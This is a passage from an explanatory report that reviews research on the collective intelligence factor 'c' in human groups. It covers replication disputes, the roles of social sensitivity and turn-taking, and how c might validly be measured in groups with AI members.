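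Across the 12 samples with a full table of correlations, 163 of 171 correlations (95%) were positive. Most were modest, with 59% between 0 and 0.3. Five of the eight negative ones came from Barlow's tasks, and the other three came from the second 2010 study. This is good evidence that groups' scores on different tasks tend to rise and fall together, but it doesn't favor one explanation over another, because low effort and separate answers would also make correlations positive.

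Rowe and colleagues also pooled the correlations between c and criterion tasks across eight samples with 857 groups in total. The average was 0.26, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.40. Seven of the samples came from the original team and its collaborators. The eighth was Rowe's own, in which c correlated at 0.10 with performance on a task that involved ranking equipment for survival on the moon.

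The results varied so much that the average is hard to interpret. The correlation between c and how quickly groups learned to coordinate in an economic game was 0.58. Among teams playing the video game League of Legends, those with higher c tended to report slightly less improvement in learning from errors over six months, a correlation of −0.15. A test for missing unfavorable studies showed no clear sign of any, though eight samples are too few for a reliable test.

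In a similar analysis of five samples, members' average intelligence correlated with the criterion tasks at only 0.06. But Rowe and colleagues also cite three earlier meta-analyses of intelligence and group performance, which included many studies unrelated to c, and in those the correlation averaged 0.28. So c predicts performance in research on c about as well as members' intelligence does in the older research. It is unclear why intelligence predicts performance so poorly in research on c, but Rowe and colleagues suspect the way it was measured. Researchers usually gave individuals one short intelligence test and averaged the scores, which hides the difference between a group of three average members and a group with one outstanding and one weak member.

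Most of these samples were small. Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists (80% power), which takes about 115 groups for a correlation of 0.26. Only four of the 19 samples had that many. The independent samples ranged from 26 to 86 groups, so a nonsignificant correlation in one of them is weak evidence that c doesn't predict anything.

The original team published its own synthesis the same year. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), including Woolley and Malone, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The total is almost the same as in the other review, but the collections differ. Riedl and colleagues found strong support for a single general factor. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, the factor accounted for 44% of the variation, and the one-factor model fit the data very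 well.

The pooled analysis largely answers the objection that the samples were too small. A correlation of 0.27 across more than a thousand groups is unlikely to be due to chance, and about half of the 22 studies had never been published, which reduces the risk that only successful studies were counted. But all 22 were the team's own, as Rowe, Hattie and Munro point out, and the analysis left out published studies by other researchers. It therefore shows only that the result is stable when this team runs the tests with its own tasks.

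The core battery on the team's online platform consists of listing uses for an object, listing words, unscrambling words, typing text, typing numbers, matrix puzzles, sudoku and memorizing pictures. The 2010 groups had to bargain and to settle a moral question, which none of these tasks requires. Rowe, Hattie and Munro argue that none of the eight is strictly a group task, since individuals could do every one alone, and that only the matrix puzzles come from intelligence testing.

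### One factor, two or three

Several researchers have tried to reconcile these results by asking which kinds of tasks have correlated scores. Graf, Gimpel and Barlow (2019), in *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams*, pooled 13 samples with 745 teams and sorted the tasks by McGrath's types. The pooled correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.17 and averaged about zero. The analysis produced three factors, but each consisted almost entirely of one type of task, so it found no factor common to all the tasks. But Rowe and colleagues, who used largely the same samples, found that nearly all the correlations were positive. The near-zero figures probably come from Graf, Gimpel and Barlow's statistical adjustment for differences between face-to-face and online work.

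They described that analysis as work in progress, and the finished version reached a different conclusion. Graf-Drasch, Gimpel and colleagues (2021) compared 21 experiments in *Task structure as a boundary condition for collective intelligence*, with Barlow and Dennis now both among the authors. They found a single factor across well-structured tasks, which have verifiably correct answers, such as logic puzzles and numerical problems. They found several factors across ill-structured tasks, which have no such answers, such as moral dilemmas and planning. This fits the second 2010 study, where moral reasoning and the shopping trip had the lowest loadings in the battery.

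Task structure alone doesn't explain Barlow and Dennis's own experiment, which found no collective intelligence factor even though two of its three main tasks were well-structured. Gimpel, Lahmer and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Facilitation of Group Work to Gain Predictable Performance*, acknowledge this and propose that it also matters whether members can work separately and add up their results. Copying a text and estimating a quantity both have clear answers, but members can divide the copying, while they have to agree on one estimate. Brainstorming and moral reasoning have no single answer, but everyone's ideas can go on a brainstorming list, while moral reasoning requires agreement. Gimpel and colleagues write that, as far as they know, all the studies that found the factor relied heavily on tasks like copying text, which have a clear answer and let members add up their work.

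This would explain why preparation produced a factor in Barlow's dissertation and why the original team's online battery produces one so consistently. It is a problem for the idea of c, though, because a common factor that appears mainly where members hardly need to coordinate would mostly measure what they can do separately. But the shopping trip, which takes some bargaining, had a respectable loading of 0.57 in the first 2010 study. The proposal also does not explain why the original team kept finding such a weak relation between c and members' intelligence.

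Rowe, Hattie and Munro borrowed a distinction from research on individuals, between fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallized intelligence (using acquired knowledge). They had 85 students in 29 groups do two vocabulary tests, matrix puzzles, a brainstorming task and a memory test about a short film. The vocabulary tests formed one factor and the other three tasks formed another, and the two factors correlated at only 0.25. They concluded that two factors fit the data better than one.

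Adding a second factor fell just short of a statistically significant improvement in fit. The chi-squared statistic, which measures the gap between the correlations a model implies and the observed ones, was 10.3 for one factor and 6.9 for two. Adding a factor always lowers this statistic, so the usual test requires a drop of more than 3.84, and here the drop was 3.3. Both models also fit badly on another common measure, the root mean square error of approximation, which should be below 0.08 and was 0.19 for one factor and 0.16 for two.

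The 29 groups aren't new evidence either, because the 2021 review had already included them from Rowe's unpublished dissertation. An exploratory analysis of 190 groups pooled from four experiments has since found the same two factors, so the distinction may be real.

Members of the original team have also moved away from treating c as undivided. In November 2025, Kommol, Riedl, Woolley and colleagues reanalyzed the same 22 studies and found that c has three parts: collective memory, collective attention and collective reasoning. The division comes from the theory, set out in *Understanding Collective Intelligence*, that a group's ability depends on how its members remember, attend and reason together. The three-part model fit the data better than the alternatives they tried, especially in established groups that had had time to develop shared habits.

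Kommol and colleagues keep a general factor above their three sub-factors, much as many psychologists keep g above verbal, spatial and other abilities. Their data can't really test that general factor, because a higher factor can nearly always reproduce the correlations among three sub-factors, just as one factor can nearly always reproduce the correlations among three tests. The improvement in fit is therefore evidence that one undivided factor is too simple, but it doesn't show whether there is a general ability above the sub-factors.

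Few newer studies come from outside the original team. *A Recipe for Dyadic Collective Intelligence for Well-Structured Tasks* reexamines the 2010 findings with pairs of people, and its full title credits cognitive ability and confidence equally, "Plus a Pinch of Social Sensitivity". That weighting is closer to Bates and Gupta than to the 2010 paper.

### What a fair reader may conclude

Groups that do well at word puzzles, typing, sudoku or matrix problems tend to do well at the others. The original team has shown this in more than a thousand groups, and most independent samples show the same pattern. The evidence for a single ability that also covers bargaining and moral judgment is much weaker. The 2010 paper's claim that one factor explains performance on "a wide variety of tasks" has therefore held up only for a narrower range of tasks than the team had in mind.

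It is still unclear whether c is more than the members' own intelligence and effort. The independent studies suggest that it may not be, but the 80% figure comes from about a hundred groups that did tasks much like an individual intelligence test. The original team's evidence that c is separate comes mostly from short tests of members' intelligence, which are bad at detecting a relation even when one exists. It could be that c reflects members' abilities in some batteries and something about their cooperation in others.

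An experiment to settle whether the collective intelligence factor (c) replicates would give the same tests to individuals and groups, include well over a hundred groups, and be run by researchers outside the original team who had published their plan in advance. In 2018, Rowe and colleagues wrote to a German team that had registered an experiment on c, but the data weren't ready.

If c mostly reflects the members' individual abilities, a higher score for a group with an AI member would not be evidence that the people in it were working together better.

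## Do social sensitivity and even turn-taking make groups smarter?

In the 2010 study, groups with more socially sensitive members and more even turn-taking tended to have a higher c. These were only correlations, but Woolley and her collaborators have since proposed that both characteristics help cause a high c.

### The proposed mechanism

Social sensitivity may make a group smarter by reducing process loss. In the 1954 aircrew study, gunners who had worked out the right answer often failed to get it adopted. A pilot who reads people well might notice that a gunner looks doubtful and ask why. The gunner's answer would make turn-taking more even and tell the crew something it would otherwise have missed.

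Woolley describes social perceptiveness, another name for social sensitivity, as the ability to take someone else's perspective and reason about their intentions, knowledge, beliefs and emotions. Psychologists also call this theory of mind. In her account, sensitive groups have a higher c because they put in more effort, plan their work better and make better use of each member's strengths.

If this is right, socially sensitive groups should share the conversation more evenly, groups that share it more evenly should do better, and changing either characteristic in an experiment should change c.

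### Reading people through text

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes test uses photographs, so it might measure only skill at reading faces. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* tested this in 2014 by comparing groups that talked in person with groups that typed. Members of each typing group sat in a large room among members of other groups and didn't know who their teammates were. The eyes test predicted c about as well for the typing groups (a correlation of 0.55) as for the in-person groups (0.53). Without two groups that had very low eyes scores, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.47.

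Engel and colleagues concluded that the test measures a broader ability to reason about other minds, which also helps people infer what a chat message leaves unstated. In their study, groups that communicated more had a higher c, with correlations of 0.52 in person and 0.47 online.

When they added the amount and spread of communication as predictors of c, the weight on the eyes test fell from 0.52 to 0.26 for in-person groups and from 0.55 to 0.38 for online groups. The drop could mean that sensitivity works partly through conversation, or that able and willing people both talk more and do better on tests. Participants took the eyes test after the group tasks, so people who had lost interest might have done badly on both.

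### The correlations in other groups

In *Speaking out of turn*, Tomprou, Kim and colleagues (2021) gave 99 pairs of people in separate rooms six tasks from the original team's online battery. Their data and those of Rowe, Hattie and Munro can be compared with the earlier work. A negative figure in the middle column means groups with less even participation had a lower c. Engel and colleagues measured participation by speaking time or words typed, and the others counted speaking turns.

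| Sample | Groups | Eyes test and c | Uneven participation and c | Eyes test and uneven participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woolley and colleagues, 2010 | up to 192 | 0.26 | −0.41 | Not reported |
| Engel and colleagues, in person | 32 | 0.53 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Engel and colleagues, typing | 36 | 0.55 | −0.41 | −0.45 |
| Tomprou and colleagues | 99 pairs | 0.33 | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| Rowe, Hattie and Munro | 29 | 0.27 | 0.19 | −0.24 |

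Rowe, Hattie and Munro found a correlation of 0.27 between the eyes test and their groups' total scores, almost identical to the 0.26 found in 2010. The correlation was not statistically significant, and critics of c cite this as a failure to replicate. But with only 29 groups, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6.

Bates and Gupta also found no significant relation between c and social sensitivity, turn-taking or the proportion of women. But even their largest studies had only a little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.26, so these results are mainly evidence against an effect as large as the one Engel and colleagues found.

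The evidence on turn-taking is less consistent. The correlation in Rowe, Hattie and Munro's groups has the opposite sign from the one in 2010, and the small sample doesn't easily explain the difference. Members of groups with uneven turns reported feeling less cohesive (−0.57), so even turn-taking may make a group more pleasant without making it smarter.

In the original team's pooled analysis of 22 studies, Riedl and colleagues found that collaboration process predicted c best, followed by individual skill and then group composition. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), process was about twice as important as skill.

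However, the comparison somewhat favors process, because the team calculates its process measures from records of what members did during the battery but measures skill separately. In the typing task, for example, typing more words raises both a group's measured effort and its score. Process measured this way would predict c well even if it depended entirely on how able and motivated the members were when they arrived.

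Riedl and colleagues also report, as the 2010 paper did, that the proportion of women in a group predicts c through social sensitivity. Engel and colleagues' typing groups only partly support this. The proportion of women correlated with c at 0.41, but the published correlations imply that social sensitivity accounts for only about 0.17 of that 0.41. In Rowe, Hattie and Munro's sample, groups with more women had slightly lower eyes scores and slightly lower group scores, though both differences could be due to chance.

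### What the eyes test measures

Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, summarize the criticisms of the eyes test. Many people without a psychological condition score near the maximum, which makes it hard to tell them apart. Answers to different items often don't agree well. The test also mixes emotion recognition with vocabulary and empathy.

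Crowding of scores near the maximum doesn't seem to be a serious problem in research on groups. In *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2023), 1,200 online workers averaged 27.6 out of 36 with a standard deviation of 4.3, so a perfect score was nearly two standard deviations above average. Poor agreement between items would make the test noisy, so studies would, if anything, have underestimated the effect of whatever it measures.

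The overlap with vocabulary is a more serious problem. Test-takers have to choose among words for complex mental states, so people who know the words better have an advantage. They would also do better in a group that unscrambles words and communicates in writing. This could explain why the eyes test predicted performance so well in groups that never saw a face, even if theory of mind played no part. Engel and colleagues' regressions don't include members' intelligence or vocabulary, so they can't rule this out. Engel and colleagues defend the test by noting that it distinguishes people with autism from others and that scores respond to the hormone oxytocin. This is evidence that the test measures something social, but vocabulary could still affect the scores.

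The eyes test also covers only a small part of theory of mind as Woolley defines it. Test-takers judge only what a stranger in a still photograph is thinking or feeling, whereas theory of mind also includes reasoning about knowledge and intentions, such as recognizing that a colleague hasn't read the latest figures or is bluffing about a deadline.

In a study of 105 pairs, Blanchard and colleagues therefore replaced it with a test in which people name the emotion in one half of a face while the other half shows a different emotion. The "pinch" of social sensitivity in their title suggests that this sensitivity still made a small contribution.

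### What a count of speaking turns can hide

Woolley, Aggarwal and Malone, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *How to Become the Smartest Group in the Room*, say that more collectively intelligent groups communicate more and participate more equally. Making participation more equal may not make a group smarter, though, because uneven participation can have several causes that also affect performance directly.

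Motivation could explain why groups with uneven turn-taking score lower. A bored member says little and does little work, so the group has both uneven turns and a low score, and making that member talk wouldn't necessarily help. Woolley describes an experiment by Glikson and others in which groups received automatic feedback on how much effort each member was making. The feedback raised c, especially in groups with less conscientious members. This is good evidence that getting people to contribute more can help a group, but the members may have improved their score by working harder rather than by having more chance to speak.

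If one member is much better at the task, the group may do best by letting that person do most of the talking. Blanchard and colleagues note that more confident members also often dominate discussions and have more influence on the decision. That helps the group only if the confident members are right.

### Choosing the members

The most direct experiment would make some people more socially sensitive and see whether their groups improved, but psychologists don't have a dependable way to do this. Kidd and Castano reported in 2013 that reading literary fiction raised scores on the eyes test, at least temporarily. Panero and others found no support for this when they tried to replicate it. Researchers can instead form groups of people who are already sensitive.

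Almaatouq and colleagues did this for sensitivity and skill at the same time. Their 1,200 participants first worked alone, taking the eyes test and solving five puzzles. Each puzzle involved assigning students to rooms to maximize the students' total satisfaction, while obeying rules such as keeping two particular students apart. The researchers then sorted people by whether they were above or below the median on each measure and formed groups of three at random within each category. Some groups were all skilled and sensitive, others all skilled but less sensitive, and so on. If skill and sensitivity were unrelated, only about one in 64 groups drawn at random from all participants would have all three members above the median on both.

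Communicating by text chat, 196 groups solved five new puzzles. Groups one standard deviation higher in average skill scored about 0.40 standard deviations higher, while groups one standard deviation higher on the eyes test scored about 0.13 standard deviations higher. Both effects were statistically significant.

Almaatouq and colleagues also tested how much each measure helped to predict the scores of groups the model hadn't seen. They shuffled one measure at a time among the groups and recorded how much worse the predictions became. By this standard, skill was nearly 12 times as important as sensitivity. That ratio is much larger than the threefold difference in effects mainly because prediction accuracy depends roughly on the square of an effect. The simple model explained 24% of the variation in group scores, and the best of 100 more elaborate models explained 45%.

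These results favor skill partly because of how the researchers measured it. They tested each person on the same kind of puzzle that the groups would solve, whereas c is supposed to matter when a group faces too many different tasks to test people on them all. The task, assigning students to rooms, also involves no bargaining and little hidden information, so a sensitive member may have had less to draw out of the others. This is still the best evidence that choosing socially sensitive members raises performance, but the effect is small.

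The evidence for how social sensitivity helps groups is poor. Groups with higher eyes scores didn't send more messages, and their members didn't take turns moving students more often. Groups that took turns more were faster but scored no higher. However, Almaatouq and colleagues measured how often members alternated rather than how evenly they contributed, so a group would count as taking turns even if two members alternated moves for the whole session and the third did nothing.

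### Changing the conversation

Tomprou and colleagues randomly assigned pairs to work over audio alone or over audio and video. Video made the conversation considerably less equal, although they had expected facial expressions to help pairs coordinate. On average, one partner took 26 more speaking turns than the other with video and 9 more without it, a difference of almost a full standard deviation.

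Video had no clear effect on c. The pairs with video scored 0.26 standard deviations lower, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 lower to 0.2 higher. If uneven turns lowered c as much as the 2010 correlation implies, the pairs with video should have scored about 0.38 lower. The result is compatible with that and also with no effect. Video could also have helped the pairs in some other way, masking any harm from uneven turns.

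Tomprou and colleagues propose that video makes turns less equal, that less equal turns make the partners' voices less synchronized in pitch and quality, and that less synchrony lowers c. Their statistical analysis supports the whole chain, but its estimated effect on c is only about 0.05 standard deviations. Only the use of video was randomly assigned, so the links from turns to synchrony and from synchrony to c are still correlations. Pairs whose work was going well might have had more equal turns, more synchrony and higher c for that reason.

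The study also has two practical problems. Faulty recordings removed 37 of the 87 pairs with video but only 10 of the 59 without it. The researchers found no demographic differences between the lost and remaining pairs, but among the remaining pairs, partners with video were further apart in age than those without it, which could affect how much each partner talks.

The other problem is how the researchers counted turns. If someone stopped for more than a second and then resumed before their partner spoke, they counted a new turn. Two people who strictly alternate can differ by at most one turn, so any larger difference comes from these pauses. A person who thinks aloud in short bursts would therefore seem to dominate a partner who speaks for just as long without pausing.

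Sensitivity predicted c in this study (0.33) but had almost no relation to how evenly partners took turns (0.03). Almaatouq and colleagues also found that sensitivity helped but had no detectable link to turn-taking, so sensitive people probably help a group mostly in some other way. They may pay closer attention to their partners. When partners could see each other, more sensitive pairs matched each other's facial expressions more closely, and pairs with closer matching had a higher c.

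### Predictions for a talkative or an attentive AI

Turn-taking equality becomes ambiguous once an AI system joins a group. Suppose that three people take 20 speaking turns each and an AI member takes 60. The people share their turns equally, with a standard deviation of 0, but the standard deviation across all four members is 17, and by the 2010 correlation the group should have a much lower c. If the AI member instead took 20 turns, each ten times as long as a person's, all four members would have equal turn counts, but the people would contribute less than a quarter of the words. A researcher would need to measure separately how evenly the people participate, how much they say in total, and how much the AI member says.

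If even participation helps because it brings out what members know, a talkative AI should do the most harm when the people hold facts that it lacks. This can happen in what psychologists call a hidden profile, a decision task in which a group can find the best option only by pooling facts that different members hold. On a matrix puzzle that the AI can solve by itself, the people's silence should do very little harm. If uneven turns are only a symptom of low motivation or unequal skill, the AI's talking should do no harm on either kind of task, unless it makes the people try less.

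If this mechanism is right, an attentive AI should make a group smarter. *An AI Theory of Mind Will Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (2024) argues that theory of mind is one of the abilities that let individuals form groups with measurable collective intelligence. Woolley suggests that a socially intelligent system could work out what each person is good at, reassign work when someone is overloaded, and notice when people are frustrated or ignoring the system. It should help most in groups whose members know different things and are reluctant to share them. Engel and colleagues' results suggest that it could do this through text alone.

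Suppose that three people average 26 on the eyes test and an AI member scores a perfect 36. The group's average rises to 28.5, an increase of about one standard deviation for groups of three. Based on the 2010 correlation, the group's c would then be roughly 0.26 standard deviations higher. But this estimate assumes that the score means the same thing for an AI system as for a person, and a system could label every photograph correctly and still never ask a quiet member for an opinion. Almaatouq and colleagues' results also suggest that on a single well-defined problem, an AI member with exceptional skill should help about three times as much as one with equally exceptional social sensitivity.

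An average may also be the wrong way to combine members' sensitivity. *The Insensitive Ruins It All*, a study of 30 student groups at a Dutch university, emphasizes a group's least sensitive member. Three perceptive people should largely make up for an AI member that ignores social cues if only the average matters. But if the least sensitive member sets the limit, adding that AI member should lower the group's c however perceptive the people are.

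## Has anyone measured the collective intelligence factor in groups with AI members?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of c in groups with AI members. Experimenters have put AI systems into groups many times, but they have nearly always given those groups a single task or a few tasks scored separately. Their experiments can show whether an AI member helps with a particular kind of work, but not whether it changes a group's general ability.

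In their review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) note that most network research covers either groups of people or groups of AI agents, and say the understanding of mixed groups is "in its infancy". Cui and Yasseri (2024), in their review *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, had already pointed out that there was no comprehensive theory of such groups. Developers of "conversational swarms", in which AI agents link many small chat rooms, have reported a "group IQ", but it is based on one kind of puzzle, so it isn't c either.

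### The closest attempts

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration Reconfigures Group Regulation from Socially Shared to Hybrid Co-Regulation*, took their tasks from research on the collective intelligence factor. They divided 71 university students into 24 groups, nearly all of three people, and gave some groups an AI facilitator, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, in their text chat. Every group discussed a case of academic misconduct until its members agreed on a judgment, and then planned a shopping trip. The facilitator asked for reasons and examples, invited others to speak and summarized the discussion, but didn't offer solutions.

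Zhang and colleagues analyzed only what the people wrote to one another. They identified episodes in which members managed their own teamwork, for example by noticing that they were stuck or agreeing to change their approach. In human-only groups, 94% of these episodes were purely joint efforts, compared with 8% in groups with the facilitator. In most episodes with the facilitator, one member guided another while the group also managed itself jointly. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how well the groups did on either task, and two tasks would have been too few to test for a common factor like c anyway.

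A larger experiment did have collective intelligence as its outcome, but the software in it did none of the groups' work. The Tepper School of Business describes it in *Unexpected Outcomes* (2024). Pranav Gupta, Anita Woolley and two others recruited more than 500 online workers into nearly 170 groups of three or four, and tested four kinds of automatic prompt against no prompt:

- A prompt to discuss members' skills and how to use them raised collective intelligence.
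- A prompt to agree on how to divide the work had no effect.
- A prompt to discuss assignments, resolve conflicts and check off finished work led to a weaker strategy, which indirectly lowered collective intelligence.
- Live feedback on how much effort each member was contributing reduced the group's total effort, and this too indirectly lowered collective intelligence.

The last result is the opposite of what Glikson and others found in the earlier feedback experiment, although Glikson worked on both. Each condition had only about 34 groups, enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations but not a much smaller one, so the prompt that appeared to have no effect may have had a modest one.

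### An AI member that only types and solves puzzles

Scoring mixed groups on the usual battery of tasks could be misleading. Suppose a group that scored exactly average on every task in the first 2010 study adds an AI member that helps only with matrix puzzles and typing. The AI raises the group's scores on those two tasks to the highest that any of the 40 human groups achieved.

| Task | Before | With the AI member | Gain in standard deviations |
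|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 28.3 | 28.3 | 0 |
| Matrix puzzles | 11.05 | 17 | 1.97 |
| Moral reasoning | 57.4 | 57.4 | 0 |
| Shopping trip | 46.9 | 46.9 | 0 |
| Typing | 596 | 1,169 | 2.17 |

The gains add up to 4.14. Dividing that total by the standard deviation of the sum of the five scores gives the change in the group's overall score, in standard deviations. The ten correlations among the tasks in Woolley and colleagues' table add up to 2.77, so the variance of the sum is 5 + 2 × 2.77 = 10.54 and its standard deviation is 3.25. The equally weighted score therefore rises by 4.14 / 3.25, or about 1.3 standard deviations, which would move an average group to about the 90th percentile.

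The real c score weights puzzles and typing more heavily (0.48 and 0.41), so it rises even more, to about 1.8. That is higher than the best human group's 1.56, even though the members cooperate no better than before.

This can reasonably be called a rise in group intelligence. Woolley and colleagues define c by what a group can do, and cooperation is a possible explanation of c, not part of its definition. If a fourth person with the same two talents had joined, a researcher would have recorded a higher c without asking whether the others now worked together better. It seems arbitrary to apply a stricter rule to an AI member.

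But the definition also requires "a wide variety of tasks", and this group improved on only two of five. Its score rises so much because the weights come from human groups, in which skill at puzzles and typing tends to go with skill at the other tasks. The factor model can be used to check whether that still holds. If a group's general ability rises by some amount, its score on each task should rise by that amount times the task's loading. The gain on puzzles implies that general ability rose by 1.97 / 0.73 = 2.7, and the gain on typing implies 2.17 / 0.69 = 3.1. If it rose by about 2.9, the group should also have gained about 11 points on brainstorming, 11 on moral reasoning and 32 on the shopping trip, but it gained nothing on any of them. The AI member made the group better at two specific tasks, and the formula for c wrongly counts this as a rise in general ability.

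A fourth person could distort the score in the same way, but rarely as much, because people who are excellent at one mental task are usually at least decent at others, and because people can only type so fast. An AI member that entered 3,000 correct words would raise the group's c by about 3.7 through typing alone, more than twice the best human group's score.

Current AI systems are good at much more than puzzles and typing. Adding one to a group might raise all five scores, and it would then be more natural to call the group generally more able. But the same system might reach those scores on its own.

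### What a valid measurement would need

Researchers should calculate the averages, standard deviations and factor weights from human-only groups, then apply them unchanged to the mixed groups. Standardizing each kind of group separately would hide any gain from adding AI. Pooling all the groups before the factor analysis would produce a factor that partly measures whether a group had an AI member. For example, if half of the groups had an AI member that raised their puzzle and typing scores by two standard deviations, the two tasks would correlate at 0.50 even if they were otherwise unrelated.

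Scores for human groups and groups with AI members are comparable only if the tasks relate to the underlying factor in the same way in both, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. Woolley and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they compared the factor structures of their two studies. Invariance could easily fail in mixed groups. If the AI member brought every group to the same score on puzzles and typing, those tasks would no longer distinguish one group from another. The remaining three tasks correlate at only 0.17 on average, so a score based on them would have a reliability of 0.38, compared with 0.66 for the full battery. If Kommol and colleagues are right that the collective intelligence factor, c, has three parts, the researcher would also need to check that memory, attention and reasoning tasks still group together as they do in human groups. An AI member with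 a perfect memory for pictures, for example, might remove the differences between groups on the memory tasks.

*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) offers a useful model for comparing scores across two kinds of group. Each participant led a team of people through six hidden-profile puzzles and a team of AI agents through six others of equivalent structure and difficulty. Half started with people and half with AI agents. The researchers predicted in advance that participants who led one kind of team well would also lead the other well. A study of c could likewise give the same people two parallel batteries, one with an AI member and one without, and check whether the groups ranked in roughly the same order both times.

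Adding an AI member also makes the group larger, so the study also needs groups of four people, in which the added member is a person. Hemmatian and colleagues write that returns to group size diminish and can turn negative as coordination gets harder, so a simple correction for group size would not be enough.

Researchers should test the AI system alone on the whole battery and score it on the human scale. Otherwise a high c for the mixed groups might only reflect the AI system's own ability. This is a serious problem with the online battery developed through the research that the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence describes in *Measuring Collective Intelligence*, because a current AI system working alone could probably do nearly all of its eight core tasks better than a group of people. A battery for mixed groups needs some tasks in which people hold information that the AI member lacks.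 The 2010 shopping trip task could work if each person had a private list and private preferences.

The c score is useful only if it predicts how a group will do on a new task. In the first 2010 study, the average checkers score was 61.8, with a standard deviation of 17.6, and c correlated with it at 0.52. A group with a c of 1.8 should therefore score about 78 at checkers. If the AI member that types and solves puzzles adds nothing to the group's checkers, the group will still score about 62, nearly one standard deviation below the prediction. The new task must also be one that the AI system can't do alone, which rules out checkers for any group whose AI member can run a checkers program.

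Detecting the average correlation of 0.26 that Rowe and colleagues found between c and criterion tasks takes about 115 groups. With 115 groups of each kind, a study would also have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in c of about 0.37 standard deviations between two kinds. Comparing groups of three people, three people with an AI member, and four people would take 1,150 participants, less than a quarter of the number in the original team's pooled data. Showing that the correlation is weaker in mixed groups than in human ones would take many more participants, but researchers who already run test batteries online could easily run the basic experiment.

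### Modeling what teammates know

Several researchers have measured related things under the name of collective intelligence or synergy. In *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, Westby and Riedl (2022) modeled how group members work out what the others know, using chat records from 145 people in 29 human-only groups of five. Each group had five minutes to solve an invented art heist by text. In this "hidden profile" task, all five members received the same clue for each question, such as who the culprit was, and each also received a private one. The six clues together made the answer obvious.

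After the experiment, Westby and Riedl paired each person with a simulated agent that saw the messages the person had sent and received. The researchers had first coded these messages by hand as a strong or weak yes or no for each possible answer. From them, the agent estimated what its own person believed and what each of the person's chat partners believed. It then combined the estimates:

belief in an answer ∝ own estimate × (partner 1's estimate)^α × (partner 2's estimate)^α × …

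The exponent α is the weight the agent gives to other people's beliefs. At α = 0 the agent ignores the partners' estimates, and at α = 1 they count as much as the person's own. Westby and Riedl also measured each person's theory of mind by finding the α that best explained that person's answer.

The people named the right culprit 66.2% of the time, while the agents, working from the same messages, were right 77.2% of the time. Westby and Riedl then simulated an intervention in which each agent sent each partner the one message that would bring the partner's estimated beliefs closest to its own. This raised accuracy to 82.1%, compared with 79.0% when the agents passed on messages at random.

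Westby and Riedl present this as evidence that such an agent could raise a team's collective intelligence beyond what people alone would achieve. But no person received any of the messages, and 82.1% is the accuracy of the simulated agents. The agents beat the people by 16 points, 11 of which came from combining the original messages better, before any intervention. The people might have ignored the extra messages. They already did worse when they had more chat partners, apparently because they couldn't take in everything they read. Westby and Riedl chose the agents' settings to maximize accuracy on these same 29 groups, so accuracy in new groups would probably be lower. The task was a single hidden profile, so the experiment could not have estimated c.

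Westby and Riedl's study may matter more for how it measures conversation. They calculated how informative each message should be to its recipient, given what the sender could infer about the recipient's beliefs. Using only the first quarter of a group's messages, this measure accounted for 8% of the variation in final performance, although that estimate is very rough because it comes from 29 groups. The eyes test accounts for at most about 3% in the original team's pooled data. The new method requires only the chat, so a researcher could apply it to groups that include AI systems without deciding what an AI system's score on the eyes test means.

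### A person's ability to work with AI

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) looked for an ability that holds across many questions, but in individuals working with a chatbot. They analyzed answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone and others with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The data also included each AI system's accuracy alone, so the study had two of the baselines needed to measure c.

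People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama got 39%. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people, Riedl and Weidmann estimated that GPT-4o raised a person's chance of a right answer by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. The systems of late 2026 are far better than either, so people would probably have less to add to them on questions like these.

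Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a method that estimates people's abilities and question difficulty together from right and wrong answers. A model that gave each person one ability for working alone and another for working with AI predicted unseen answers better than a model with a single ability. The two abilities correlated at 0.34. Among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three, the correlation was 0.64, with a plausible upper limit of 0.79. Even at that limit, 38% of the variation in the ability to work with AI would be unrelated to solo ability (1 − 0.79² = 0.38).

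The jump from 0.34 to 0.64 is a reason for caution, though. The link between c and members' intelligence also looked weak in studies with short individual tests. A longer solo test might show an even closer link between the two abilities.

Their definition of synergy is broader than strong synergy in teams because it covers any gain from the joint process, including a person's good judgment about when to accept the AI system's answer. A stricter comparison covers only questions that the person and the AI system would each probably have got wrong alone. On these, the pairs scored 4.6 points higher (plausible range 0.9 to 8.1) than they would have by always taking the more accurate partner's answer. In a second dataset, where the AI system gave advice but people couldn't discuss it, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the system got wrong.

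People whose prompts took more account of what the AI system knew and needed to know also benefited more from it, but they didn't reliably perform better when working alone. This resembles the original team's finding that social sensitivity matters in groups. But language models rated the prompts, and a clear, complete prompt could get both a high rating and a good answer even if its writer had no insight into what the system knew or needed. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that they can't establish cause.

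To measure the collective intelligence factor, c, researchers would still have to estimate the ability of whole groups instead of individuals, and include tasks other than choosing an answer from a list.

### AI systems as teammates and as whole teams

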